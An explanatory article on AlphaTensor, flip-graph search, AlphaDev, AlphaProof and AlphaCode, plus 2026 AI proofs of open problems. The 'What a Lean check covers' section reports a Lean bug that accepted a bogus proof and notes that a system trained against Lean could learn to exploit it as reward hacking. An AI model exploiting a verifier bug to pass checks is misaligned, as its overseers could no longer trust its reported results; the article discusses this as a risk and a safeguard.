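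AlphaTensor also uses its value function differently, because only its best game matters, whereas in Go every game counts and so the average result matters. There is also no opponent or chance event to disrupt a good sequence of moves once the program has found it. The network therefore predicts the distribution of likely results, and the search uses the average of the best quarter. Suppose that half the games from one position finish in 45 more moves and half in 51, while every game from another position finishes in 47. The second position has the better average, 47 against 48, but AlphaTensor would rate the first higher because its best quarter averages 45.

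AlphaTensor's training on its own games is still *search as teacher*, with the visit shares as targets. Fawzi and colleagues smoothed these shares because merging positions can give some positions ten times as many visits as others. Training a single network on all sizes up to 5×5 worked better than training a separate one for each size. A run took about a week.

### What AlphaTensor found

AlphaTensor matched or beat the best known number of multiplications for every size in this range. Its best-known result is an algorithm that multiplies 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's method applied twice. The algorithm works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Applied repeatedly to matrices of 4,096 rows and columns, it would take about 22% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor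 found nothing below 49, and AlphaEvolve first lowered the count to 48 in 2025.

AlphaTensor's improvements for ordinary numbers included an algorithm that multiplies a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix using 76 multiplications, down from the previous record of 80. Fawzi and colleagues also combined its algorithms for small matrices to improve the records for more than 70 larger sizes.

AlphaTensor also found over 14,000 different 49-multiplication algorithms for 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers, no two of which are related by a symmetry such as reordering the factors. The only one known before was Strassen's method applied twice. AlphaTensor also solved small cases of multiplying a skew-symmetric matrix, in which each entry is minus its mirror image across the diagonal, by a list of n numbers. Fawzi and colleagues noticed a pattern in these solutions and proved that it works for every n, using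 (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications. For n = 10 that is 54, compared with 90 for the schoolbook method.

Fewer multiplications do not guarantee a faster program, because speed also depends on the additions, on memory and on how the compiler arranges the work. In a separate experiment, Fawzi and colleagues added a reward for measured speed. Whenever AlphaTensor completed a correct algorithm for combining 4×4 blocks, they compiled it, timed it on matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, and subtracted a multiple of the running time from the score. They did this for Nvidia's V100 and Google's TPU v2 chips. The resulting algorithms ran faster than Strassen's method applied twice, even though they used more additions and no fewer multiplications, because the compiler could merge the additions into efficient groups. An algorithm tuned for one chip did less well on the other. AlphaTensor needed no information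 about the hardware except the running times.

### Random walks without a neural network

Fawzi and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no earlier computational method could handle the 4×4 case. One earlier method, exhaustive search with logic solvers, can run for days without finding a 23-multiplication algorithm for 3×3 matrices, as Perminov (2026) notes in *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats*. Another, numerical optimisation, produces approximate solutions that people then have to make exact.

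Later in October 2022, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer replied with an improvement on one of AlphaTensor's results, using a much simpler method with no neural network. *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z₂⁵ˣ⁵ is still not the end of the story* (2022), whose title includes the initials of AlphaTensor's thirteen authors, gave a 47-multiplication algorithm for 4×4 matrices modulo 2 that is not equivalent to AlphaTensor's, and reduced the count for 5×5 matrices from AlphaTensor's 96 to 95.

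Their method, which they call a flip graph, starts with a correct algorithm and changes it in small steps that keep it correct. A *flip* takes two terms that share a factor and rewrites them as two other terms with the same sum. A *reduction* applies when some terms have become similar enough to merge into fewer. The complex product again gives a small example. Writing R for the real part and I for the imaginary part, two flips and a reduction lead from the schoolbook method to the three-multiplication trick:

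```
schoolbook      a·c·R  +  a·d·I  −  b·d·R  +  b·c·I
flip on a       a·c·(R+I)  +  a·(d−c)·I  −  b·d·R  +  b·c·I
flip on b       a·c·(R+I)  +  a·(d−c)·I  −  b·(c+d)·R  +  b·c·(R+I)
reduction       (a+b)·c·(R+I)  +  a·(d−c)·I  −  b·(c+d)·R
```

After the second flip, the first and last terms differ only in a and b, so they merge. In *Flip Graphs for Polynomial Multiplication*, Chen and Kauers (2025) also use flips to derive Karatsuba's well-known algorithm, which makes the same kind of saving for polynomials.

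For matrices, the program has no way to predict which flips will lead to a reduction, so it picks them at random. Kauers and Moosbauer report that a program in C can take 100 million steps within minutes and needs almost no memory. For 3×3 matrices, more than 95% of walks of up to 10 million steps went from 27 multiplications to 23. For larger sizes, they kept a pool of 20,000 algorithms with the same number of multiplications, walked from random members until they had 20,000 algorithms with one fewer, and repeated this with the new pool.

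A position in TensorGame is an unfinished algorithm, and its quality is known only when the game ends, dozens of moves later. A random walk through the flip graph instead moves between complete, correct algorithms, so the program can stop at any time and keep the best one so far. Each step also takes very little compute, because modulo 2 it comes down to a few operations on bits, while AlphaTensor has to run a large network for each new position in its search tree.

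These results show that learning was not necessary to reach 47 multiplications. The evidence is more mixed for 5×5 matrices. Kauers and Moosbauer got down only to 97 when they started from the schoolbook method, but they reached 95 in seconds when they started from AlphaTensor's 96. AlphaTensor had therefore found a region of the search space that the random walks had not yet reached. It had also shown that 4×4 matrices could be multiplied modulo 2 with fewer than 49 multiplications, which may have made the search look more worthwhile to others.

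Kauers and Moosbauer also tested whether their results carry over to ordinary numbers. They start with a solution modulo 2 and try to build one modulo 4, then modulo 8, and so on, solving a set of linear equations at each step. If the equations have no solution, the algorithm can't be extended. They had more than 100,000 of the 47-multiplication algorithms, but none could be extended even to modulo 4. Other results did carry over to ordinary numbers, lowering the 5×5 record from 98 multiplications to 97 and the record for a 4×4 times a 4×5 matrix from AlphaTensor's 63 to 62.

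### Where the records stand

The table gives the number of multiplications modulo 2.

| Matrices | Before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor | Flip graphs, 2022 | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 times 4×4 | 49 | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| 4×4 times 4×5 | 64 | 63 | 60 | 60 |
| 4×5 times 5×5 | 80 | 76 | 76 | 73 |
| 5×5 times 5×5 | 98 | 96 | 95 | 93 |

The improvements since 2022 in the last column came from better versions of the random walk. One group added a step that splits a term in two, which temporarily raises the count but lets the walk leave a dead end. Moosbauer and Michael Poole reached 93 for 5×5 matrices by searching only among algorithms with a certain symmetry, a much smaller space. Perminov (2026), in *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product*, improved the algorithms for 207 of 680 sizes up to 16×16 on a laptop and a desktop computer, in runs of several days to two weeks. About a tenth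 of these improvements came directly from the random walks, and most of the others came from a more efficient way of combining small algorithms into large ones.

Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026) run the walk on a graphics chip at more than a billion steps per second in *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂*. Starting from the schoolbook method's 64 multiplications, their program found a 47-multiplication algorithm for 4×4 matrices in all ten test runs, in 40 seconds on average. AlphaTensor took far longer, a week of training, but the times are not directly comparable because AlphaTensor covered dozens of sizes at once, ran on older hardware, and was trained before anyone knew that 47 was possible. The same program also lowered the 7×7 record modulo 2 from 248 multiplications to 245.

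AlphaTensor's 47 is still the lowest known number of multiplications modulo 2. The University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, an entry in the main online catalogue of these records, also credits AlphaTensor with the 76-multiplication algorithm for ordinary numbers. For 3×3 matrices, the lowest known number has been 23 since 1976. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices*, a dataset from November 2026, collects algorithms that use 23 multiplications, and recent work on them tries to reduce the number of additions.

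Flip graphs have not replaced everything AlphaTensor did. Medley and colleagues leave direct search for algorithms that run fast on particular hardware to future work, but AlphaTensor did a version of this in 2022. A random walk could in principle time its algorithms too, but timing takes far longer than a flip, so the walk would lose much of its speed advantage.

### AlphaDev: programs built one instruction at a time

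In June 2023 DeepMind published AlphaDev, which applies the AlphaZero method to short programs in assembly language, whose instructions a processor carries out almost directly. The state is the program so far and the contents of the processor's registers and memory when the program runs on example inputs. Each move adds one instruction. The reward depends on whether the program's outputs are correct and how fast it runs. Timing every candidate would take too long, so AlphaDev measured the speed of fewer than 0.002% of its programs and used learned estimates for the rest.

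AlphaDev mainly targeted sorting very short lists, which larger sorting programs do over and over. Correctness is easy to check because a program that only compares and moves values is correct if it handles every possible order of its inputs, and three numbers have only 13, counting ties. AlphaDev's programs made the sorting routines in a standard C++ library up to 70% faster for short lists and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. The library's maintainers adopted them, the first change to those routines in over a decade. For lists of up to four numbers, AlphaDev found a program 29 instructions shorter than the human benchmark. It also sped up a hashing function, which turns data into short codes for quick lookup, by up to 30%.

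The discovery that attracted the most attention saved one instruction in the program for sorting three numbers. Part of that program computes the smallest of A, B and C. If an earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, the program only needs the smaller of A and B. Within days, the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos reported that the language model GPT-4 had found the same saving when prompted with the original code, and joked that no reinforcement learning was needed. His example shows that other methods could find this saving. But GPT-4 only had to find one unnecessary instruction in a nearly optimal program, while AlphaDev built its program from nothing. The example also doesn't cover the longer programs.

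DeepMind had itself compared AlphaDev with a method that makes random changes to a program and keeps the useful ones, giving that method at least as much computing power and time. Timing the program after every change made it impractical to optimise directly for speed, so DeepMind had the method look for short programs and picked the fastest correct one at the end. This is some evidence that learned estimates help when the real measurement is slow. But this comparison covers only one alternative, and Fawzi and colleagues could not have compared AlphaTensor with the random walks that later overtook its records, because nobody had published that method yet.

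## AlphaProof: tree search over formal proofs

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev build an algorithm one move at a time, and a program can check the result. DeepMind's AlphaProof builds mathematical proofs the same way, in a language that lets software check every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis calls AlphaProof the "most direct descendant" of AlphaGo's architecture. AlphaProof keeps AlphaZero's search with few changes, but its network learns from different training data.

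### A proof as a one-player game

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for mathematical statements and their proofs. A small program at its core, the kernel, checks the proofs. People usually enter *tactics*, short commands that each carry out a proof step, instead of writing the proof in the form the kernel reads. After each tactic, Lean updates the *proof state*, which lists the known facts and the goals still to prove.

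The following proof establishes that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true (∧ means "and"):

```
tactic           known fact      goals left
(start)          none            P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P
intro h          h : P ∧ Q       Q ∧ P
constructor      h : P ∧ Q       Q  and, separately,  P
exact h.right    h : P ∧ Q       P
exact h.left                     none
```

The tactic `intro h` assumes P ∧ Q and names the assumption h. Then `constructor` splits the goal into its two halves, and each of the last two tactics proves one half from the matching half of h.

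In AlphaProof's game, the state is the proof state and a move is a tactic, written as text. The game ends when no goals are left or the compute budget runs out. Each tactic gives a reward of −1, as each multiplication does in TensorGame, but when a tactic splits a goal, only the longest branch counts. The proof above uses four tactics, but each half needs only one after the split, so the starting state has a value of −3. The value function therefore predicts the number of steps left on the longest branch. A shorter proof follows `intro h` with `simp [h]`, which uses h to simplify the goal and completes the proof. With that proof, the starting state has a value of −2.

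Hubert and colleagues scored a split by its longest branch, rather than the sum of its branches, because this encourages the program to split goals evenly. Two branches of five steps each score −5 from that point, while branches of one and nine steps score −9, although both splits total ten steps.

AlphaProof can also try to disprove a statement. A special command replaces the goal with its negation, and the game goes on as before.

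### Searching among tactics

The network has 3 billion weights. One part reads the proof state as text, a second, the policy, writes candidate tactics, and a third estimates the value. DeepMind first trained the network to predict text, on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and then to imitate about 300,000 steps from Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. AlphaGo Zero could start from random weights because random legal moves still finish a game of Go and produce a winner, but an untrained AlphaProof would write random text, which is almost never a valid tactic, let alone a proof.

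Because a tactic can be any piece of text, the search samples a few from the policy at each state, as Sampled MuZero does. Lean runs each one, and the search drops those that fail and merges those that lead to the same state. It then converts the estimated number of steps left, T, into a score of γ^(T−1), where γ is slightly below 1, and uses that score in AlphaZero's formula to select among the remaining tactics. If γ were 0.9, a goal one step from completion would score 1 and a goal ten steps away would score 0.39.

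A fixed sample may miss the one tactic that works, so the program samples again at states that the search visits often. It draws a new batch whenever the number of batches so far is at most C·N^α, where N is the number of visits and C and α are constants. With C = 1 and α = ½, for example, a state would have 3 batches after 4 visits and 11 after 100. Most states get few visits, so the extra batches go mainly to the promising ones.

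Splitting a goal requires another change, because the program then has to prove every subgoal, whereas at an ordinary state one successful tactic is enough. At these splits, called *AND nodes*, the selection formula uses 1 minus the score, so the search favors the subgoal that looks hardest. With the numbers above, a three-step subgoal gets 0.19 and a ten-step subgoal gets 0.61, so the search works on the ten-step one first unless the exploration bonus outweighs the difference. This order reduces the effort wasted on easy subgoals when the hard one has no proof.

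AlphaProof runs one search per attempt and never commits to a tactic. AlphaZero has to commit to a move after each search so that its opponent can reply, but AlphaProof has no opponent, and Lean can return to any earlier state. If a line of tactics looks good for 1,000 passes and then turns out badly, the next pass can go back to an alternative near the root.

### Learning from finished proofs

When a search finds a proof, AlphaProof extracts it and trains the policy to predict the tactic at each state along the proof, whereas AlphaGo Zero trains its policy on visit shares. AlphaProof trains the value function on the number of steps that remained at each state. If the search finds no proof, the program discards the whole attempt.

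Suppose 900 of the first 1,000 passes go through tactic A and 100 through tactic B, and then B leads to a proof. AlphaGo Zero's rule would set targets of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, but AlphaProof trains the policy towards B alone. In Go, the visit count is the best available evidence about which move is better, whereas a proof that Lean has accepted establishes that B works. AlphaProof therefore still trains the policy on what the search finds, but only on complete proofs.

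The drawback is that AlphaProof learns nothing from a failed proof search, whereas in Go the value network learns from the loser's positions as well as the winner's. The value function also trains only on states from which the search reached a proof, so it learns how long proofs tend to be, not how likely it is that a proof exists. And the network can't improve if every problem is too hard for it. It needs a large supply of problems that it solves on some attempts but not others, so a scheduling program, the matchmaker, favours these.

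### Eighty million exercises

Unlike a Go program, which starts every game from the same empty board, a prover needs a new problem each time, and people have written far fewer problems in Lean than in ordinary language. DeepMind therefore trained a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate problems into Lean, a task known as *auto-formalisation*.

Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand. For about 50 of them, they also wrote out their reasoning, which Gemini used as a model for explaining other translations. The translator then practised on problems with a known correct translation. AlphaProof checked each attempt by trying to prove it equivalent to the correct statement, and the successful attempts became training data. The set of examples grew to about 70,000. DeepMind used the translator to turn about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements,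 by translating each problem in many different ways and returning to it whenever the translator improved.

Many of these translations are wrong. On 50 representative olympiad problems, the final system's translation was right 60% of the time, with 81% in algebra and 33% in combinatorics. These errors matter little for training, because Lean can check a proof or disproof of the translated statement even if it differs from the original. For example, n² is greater than n for every whole number n above 1. If the translation omits "above 1", the statement becomes false, but AlphaProof can disprove it by trying n = 1, and the disproof is as good a training example as a proof. The mistake would matter only if someone took the result as an answer to the original problem.

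### Training on a single problem

If a long search fails, AlphaProof can train further on that one problem. Hubert and colleagues call this *test-time reinforcement learning*. Gemini writes variants of the problem in Lean, such as special cases, generalisations, possible intermediate results and analogous problems. A program makes other variants by systematically altering the assumptions or the goal. The most promising variants are used as examples for generating more, over up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands.

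AlphaProof then copies its network and trains the copy on the original problem and its variants, using the same loop of search and learning. At first, the copy may solve only the easy variants. Training on their proofs improves its guesses, which helps it solve harder variants, and eventually it may solve the original. This produces a network specialized for one problem, though DeepMind can also train one network on several problems at once. Unlike the earlier systems, AlphaProof keeps learning during the test.

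Hubert and colleagues measured the effect on 258 past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, and 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. A TPU-minute is one minute of computation on one of Google's TPU chips.

| Average compute per problem | Method | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
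| 2 TPU-minutes | search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | test-time RL | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | test-time RL | 58.3% | 56.1% |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had the best earlier result on the same Putnam problems, 5.3%, so AlphaProof was far ahead even with two minutes of search. From the top row of the table to the bottom, compute rises by a factor of 360,000, and the number of olympiad problems solved rises from about 86 to about 150.

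The table doesn't show how much of the later gain comes from learning on variants, because no row reports plain search at 50 or 500 TPU-days. Between 2 minutes and 12 hours of search, each tenfold increase in compute added about 4 percentage points on the olympiad problems. At that rate, search would reach about 52% at 50 TPU-days and 56% at 500, not far below test-time RL. Search with a fixed network may well level off before then, since it keeps drawing from the same distribution of tactics, but confirming this would require a direct comparison.

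The gains also depended heavily on the subject. With test-time RL, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics.

### The 2024 olympiad

DeepMind froze AlphaProof before the July 2024 olympiad and then ran it on the new problems. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, because translation was not part of the test. One combinatorics problem was so awkward to express in Lean that their attempts on the first day failed.

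Some of the problems ask for an answer, such as all the functions with a certain property, as well as a proof. Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each of these problems, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong candidates for the first problem and 98% for the second, but only 7% for the sixth. It then tried to prove the rest.

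AlphaProof solved three of the five problems, two in algebra and one in number theory, after two to three days of test-time RL on each. One of these was Problem 6, the hardest in the competition, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system, solved the geometry problem. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave all four solutions full marks. The total of 28 points out of 42 was a silver-medal score, one point short of gold, although AlphaProof took far longer than contestants are allowed.

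### General language models take over

In 2025, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a general language model given extra time to reason, reached gold-medal level at the olympiad. It wrote its proofs in natural language, so it needed neither a Lean translation nor a specialised prover. Hassabis attributes the result to "an approach inspired by AlphaGo", which could mean a search tree, reinforcement learning or simply more test-time compute.

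A clear advantage of working in natural language is that it doesn't limit a system to the concepts in Lean's library. Every AlphaProof move has to be a valid Lean tactic, so AlphaProof could not attempt the geometry problem, which needed concepts the library lacked. Hubert and colleagues expect research mathematics to be harder still because it requires inventing new concepts.

Lean also requires proofs of things that mathematicians take for granted. In *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of a well-known theorem about randomised algorithms. One step assumes that a computer can quickly combine a few strings of bits. This is too obvious to mention in a written proof, but proving it in Lean is very complicated. A model that reasons in ordinary language can leave such details for later. This is a plausible reason general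 models overtook specialised provers, though general models are also much larger and have been trained on far more mathematics.

In 2026, general models moved on to famous open problems. In September, an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. On October 6, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean, as Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

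On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture. The result concerns two functions of a table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For the 2×2 table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas for larger tables also differ only in their signs. Computing the determinant of an n×n table takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows like a fixed power of n, but the new proofs establish that no fixed power is enough for the permanent.

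According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of the form 2 to the power of a constant times (log n)^(4/3). This bound eventually exceeds any fixed power n^k, which equals 2^(k·log n), because (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds any multiple of log n. OpenAI's exponent is 5/4 instead of 4/3, as Aaronson (2026) notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, so the number of steps required may be much higher than either bound.

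OpenAI's models also answered a question behind AlphaTensor's work, which is how low the exponent of matrix multiplication can go. Researchers had spent decades lowering it from Strassen's 2.81. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) recounts how OpenAI brought it down to 2.25 in October and proved in November that it can go no lower. AlphaTensor's game could not have produced the November proof, because a finished game gives an algorithm for one size of matrix and no number of games can rule out a better one.

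### The search behind the 2026 proofs

The developers have disclosed much less about these systems than DeepMind did about AlphaProof. In the best-documented case, from August 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude write a complete Lean formalisation of a known human proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents worked on it for 11 days, wrote about six billion tokens and proved some 30,000 intermediate theorems.

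At first, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. The graph resembles AlphaProof's AND nodes in that a theorem is complete only when everything it depends on has a proof. But the agents decided where to work next by reading the graph rather than using a selection formula, and a researcher occasionally told them which part to prioritize.

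OpenAI has published mainly figures on the scale of its Navier–Stokes effort. Axios, in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), reported roughly 10,000 agents and a cost in the millions of dollars. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI says the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens before finding the solution after about 88 hours. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to formalise and check it in Lean.

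Most of the October results, by contrast, came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates 1 to 20 million tokens per result, thousands of times fewer than for Navier–Stokes. The model solved 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it received, or about 9%. OpenAI published the prompts and a condensed summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the solved problems, so there is little evidence of how many approaches the model tried on the others or how it chose among them.

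The disclosure for VP ≠ VNP is even shorter. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found the proof and wrote both the 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean. This identifies Lean as the verifier but doesn't give enough detail to compare the search with AlphaProof's.

Lean plays a different part in at least some of this work than it does in AlphaProof, which runs Lean after every move and never adds a failed tactic to the tree. In the Navier–Stokes project, the agents found the argument first and the formalisation came afterwards. Anthropic describes something in between, where Claude often formalises parts of a new result while still working on it and appears to use these formalisations to test its ideas, much as it might run a numerical simulation.

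### What a Lean check covers

A Lean check guarantees that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but someone still has to compare that statement with the intended one. This was easy for Fermat's Last Theorem because Mathlib already contained the statement, and a program confirmed that Claude had proved that exact statement. New research often needs new definitions, any of which may contain a mistake. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, warns that people still need to check that the statements are faithful to the originals. Wrong translations did no harm in AlphaProof's training, but they would be serious errors when formalizing research.

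The Lean version can also prove less than the paper. In October 2026, OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, which concerns how fast an algorithm can solve certain logic puzzles. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than its paper. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for only 42% of the problems in OpenAI's October release. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

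Lean can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a very short bogus proof that Lean 4.33.1 showed as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to that one, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. A system that trains against Lean could learn to exploit a bug like this, so reward hacking is possible even in formal mathematics. AlphaProof has a partial safeguard. Its search uses temporary placeholders for goals it has set aside, but afterwards it runs the complete proof through the standard version of Lean and confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three usual axioms.

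## AlphaCode: a million candidate programs, filtered and grouped

In February 2022 DeepMind introduced AlphaCode, a system that writes programs for programming contests. It searches by sampling up to a million complete programs for one problem and then choosing a few to submit. Several of its developers had worked on AlphaZero and MuZero, but AlphaCode has no search tree, no self-play and no value function to guide it step by step.

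### Ten submissions

In a typical contest, competitors have about three hours to solve 5 to 10 problems. Each problem describes a task in words, often as a story, and includes one or more example tests, which show an input and the correct output. Competitors submit each program to a server, which runs it on hidden tests and reports whether it passed them all within the time and memory limits. Wrong submissions carry a penalty.

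*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) limited the system to 10 submissions per problem. Contest rules allow more, but the limit imitates the effect of penalties for wrong submissions and keeps the system from using the hidden tests to sort through its samples. AlphaCode therefore has to generate at least one correct program and select it as one of its ten submissions, using only what human competitors can see.

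A tree search over partial programs would be hard to guide. Li and colleagues point out that changing a single character can completely alter what a program does. It is also difficult to judge whether a partial program is useful, because half a C++ program usually doesn't run. Lean, by contrast, reports the remaining goals after every tactic.

### Training on right and wrong programs

AlphaCode's language models, the largest with 41 billion weights, first learned to predict 715 GB of public GitHub code in 12 programming languages. After this stage alone, a model with 1 billion weights solved none of the contest problems held back from training for validation, even with 13,000 samples per problem.

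The second stage used CodeContests, a dataset built by DeepMind. It has 13,328 training problems with an average of more than 900 human submissions each, and well over half of these submissions are wrong. The training program adds a line to each problem that labels the submission as correct or incorrect, so that the model can learn from wrong submissions without imitating them. When AlphaCode writes its own programs, this label is always set to correct. The model was also trained to predict whether a submission was correct, which is the closest AlphaCode comes to a value function, but it doesn't use these predictions when it samples. Together, the two additions raised the 1-billion-weight model's solve rate from 6.8% to 10.6% with 1,000 samples per problem, but only from 22.4% to 23.2% with a million.

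The training objective is a variant of GOLD, an *offline* reinforcement learning method, meaning that it learns from a fixed collection of recorded attempts. Ordinary training gives every token of every human solution the same weight. GOLD gives more weight to tokens that the model already considers likely:

```
weight = max(√P, 0.05)
```

GOLD weights each token of a human solution by the square root of the probability that the model gives it. If two solutions diverge at some point, and the model gives one continuation a probability of 0.64 and the other 0.01, their weights are 0.8 and 0.1, so training mostly reinforces the first. This suits a model that needs to find only one correct program, because it can neglect most of the other ways of writing it. With 100,000 samples, GOLD added 1.3 percentage points to the smaller model's solve rate.

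This concentration is a drawback, as it was for the move probabilities in AlphaGo's search, because a million near-copies of one program are no better than a single copy. To get variety, AlphaCode writes half its programs in Python and half in C++, draws tokens with a fair amount of randomness, and adds a randomly chosen difficulty rating and topic tags to the problem. The tags affect the model's approach. On a problem about prime numbers, it found 29 correct programs with the tag "number theory" and 9 with "brute force", from the same number of samples.

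### One problem from start to finish

A problem called Backspace gives two strings, s and t. Someone types s letter by letter but can replace any keystroke with backspace, which deletes the last letter still on the screen. The program has to decide whether the result can be t.

AlphaCode found a correct method that works backwards from the ends of both strings. If the last letters match, the method moves to the preceding letter in each string. If they don't, it removes two letters from s, the one that the backspace replaces and the one it deletes. For s = wlclsnht and t = ct, the final t matches, the method removes the pairs "nh" and "ls", and then c matches, so the answer is yes.

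Two simpler rules are wrong. One answers yes if s ends with t, and the other if the letters of t appear in s in the right order. The first four rows below are the example tests, and the last comes from the hidden tests:

```
s           t        correct    s ends with t    letters in order
ababa       ba       YES        YES              YES
ababa       bb       NO         NO               YES
aaa         aaaa     NO         NO               NO
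aababa      ababa    YES        YES              YES

wlclsnht    ct       YES        NO               YES
```

AlphaCode first runs all its samples on the example tests and discards those that fail. This removes any program that uses the letters-in-order rule, which gives the wrong answer on the second test. A program that checks only the end of s remains because it passes all four tests. Across all problems, the filter removes more than 99% of the samples. On the problems the largest model solves, about 1.5% of samples pass on average, which would leave about 15,000 programs out of a million. On roughly a tenth of problems, no sample passes.

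Fifteen thousand programs are still far too many for ten submissions, and many do the same thing in slightly different code, so AlphaCode groups them by behaviour. A separate model, trained to write test inputs, produces 50 new inputs for the problem, and AlphaCode runs up to 8,192 of the remaining programs on them. Nobody knows the right answers for these inputs, so AlphaCode can't use them to check which programs are correct. But two programs that give different outputs can't both be right, unless the problem accepts several answers. AlphaCode puts programs whose outputs all agree into the same cluster. An input like wlclsnht and ct separates the correct programs from those that check only the end of s.

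AlphaCode then submits one program from each cluster, starting with the largest. If there were six clusters for Backspace, the first six submissions would be one program from each, and the last four would come from the four largest. If programs that check only the end of s formed the largest cluster and correct programs the second largest, the second submission would succeed. Li and colleagues suggest that starting with the largest clusters works because programs can be wrong in many different ways, while correct ones tend to behave alike.

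### More samples or a better model

The table shows the share of 117 validation problems that AlphaCode solved within 10 submissions. All the training data predates these problems.

| Samples per problem | 9 billion weights | 41 billion weights | 41 billion, with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9% | 16.9% | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 22.6% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 27.1% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
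| 1,000,000 | 30.1% | 31.8% | 34.2% |

With clustering, each tenfold increase in samples added 2.4 to 5.6 percentage points to the share of problems solved. Even at the highest rate, solving half the problems would take more than 600 million samples per problem.

A better model gains more from each tenfold increase in samples. The two models were level at 1,000 samples, but the larger one was ahead by 1.7 points at a million. Interpolating between the rows, the smaller model would need roughly 230,000 samples to match the larger one's result with 100,000. Each sample from the larger model takes more computation, but Li and colleagues found that, with a large enough budget, the larger model performed better even at equal computation.

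The samples depend closely on the meaning of the problem. When Li and colleagues changed a statement to ask for the smallest product of two neighbouring numbers instead of the largest, the share of samples that solved the original problem fell from 17.1% to 0.1%. They also tested whether copying would work by trying one solution from each training problem on the validation problems, and none solved any of them.

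The researchers compared AlphaCode with people on ten contests held in December 2021 on Codeforces, a programming contest website, each with more than 5,000 participants. They simulated taking part with 7,500 TPU chips and submitted the chosen programs after the contests had ended. Over three runs, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3%, about the level of the median competitor. Its results in single contests ranged from the top 20.9% to the top 73.9%. The setup favoured AlphaCode slightly because, where a problem accepts several answers, the researchers replaced the example outputs with the ones most human solutions give. This affected about five of the problems it solved.

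The three runs used the same samples in different orders, with new inputs for the clustering, so they also show how much success depended on which samples were chosen for submission. On one problem with the lowest difficulty rating, the pool contained a correct program every time, but the first run used up its ten submissions without success. The second run, which ignored the limit, succeeded after 345 wrong submissions, and the third after 7.

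### Tests that accept wrong programs

The contests on Codeforces used the site's hidden tests, but the validation results relied on the copies of those tests in CodeContests. The site doesn't display tests longer than about 400 characters in full, so the copies lacked many of the most demanding ones. Li and colleagues hand-checked one passing program for each of 50 problems that a model had apparently solved. With the raw tests, 62% of these programs were wrong.

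They generated up to 200 more tests per problem by making small random changes to existing inputs, such as raising a number by one or swapping two characters. To get the right output for a new input, they ran 30 correct human programs on it and kept the test only if all 30 agreed. They dropped problems that still had too few useful tests. The average number of tests per problem rose from 12 to 204, and in a new check of 50 programs, the share that were wrong fell to 4%.

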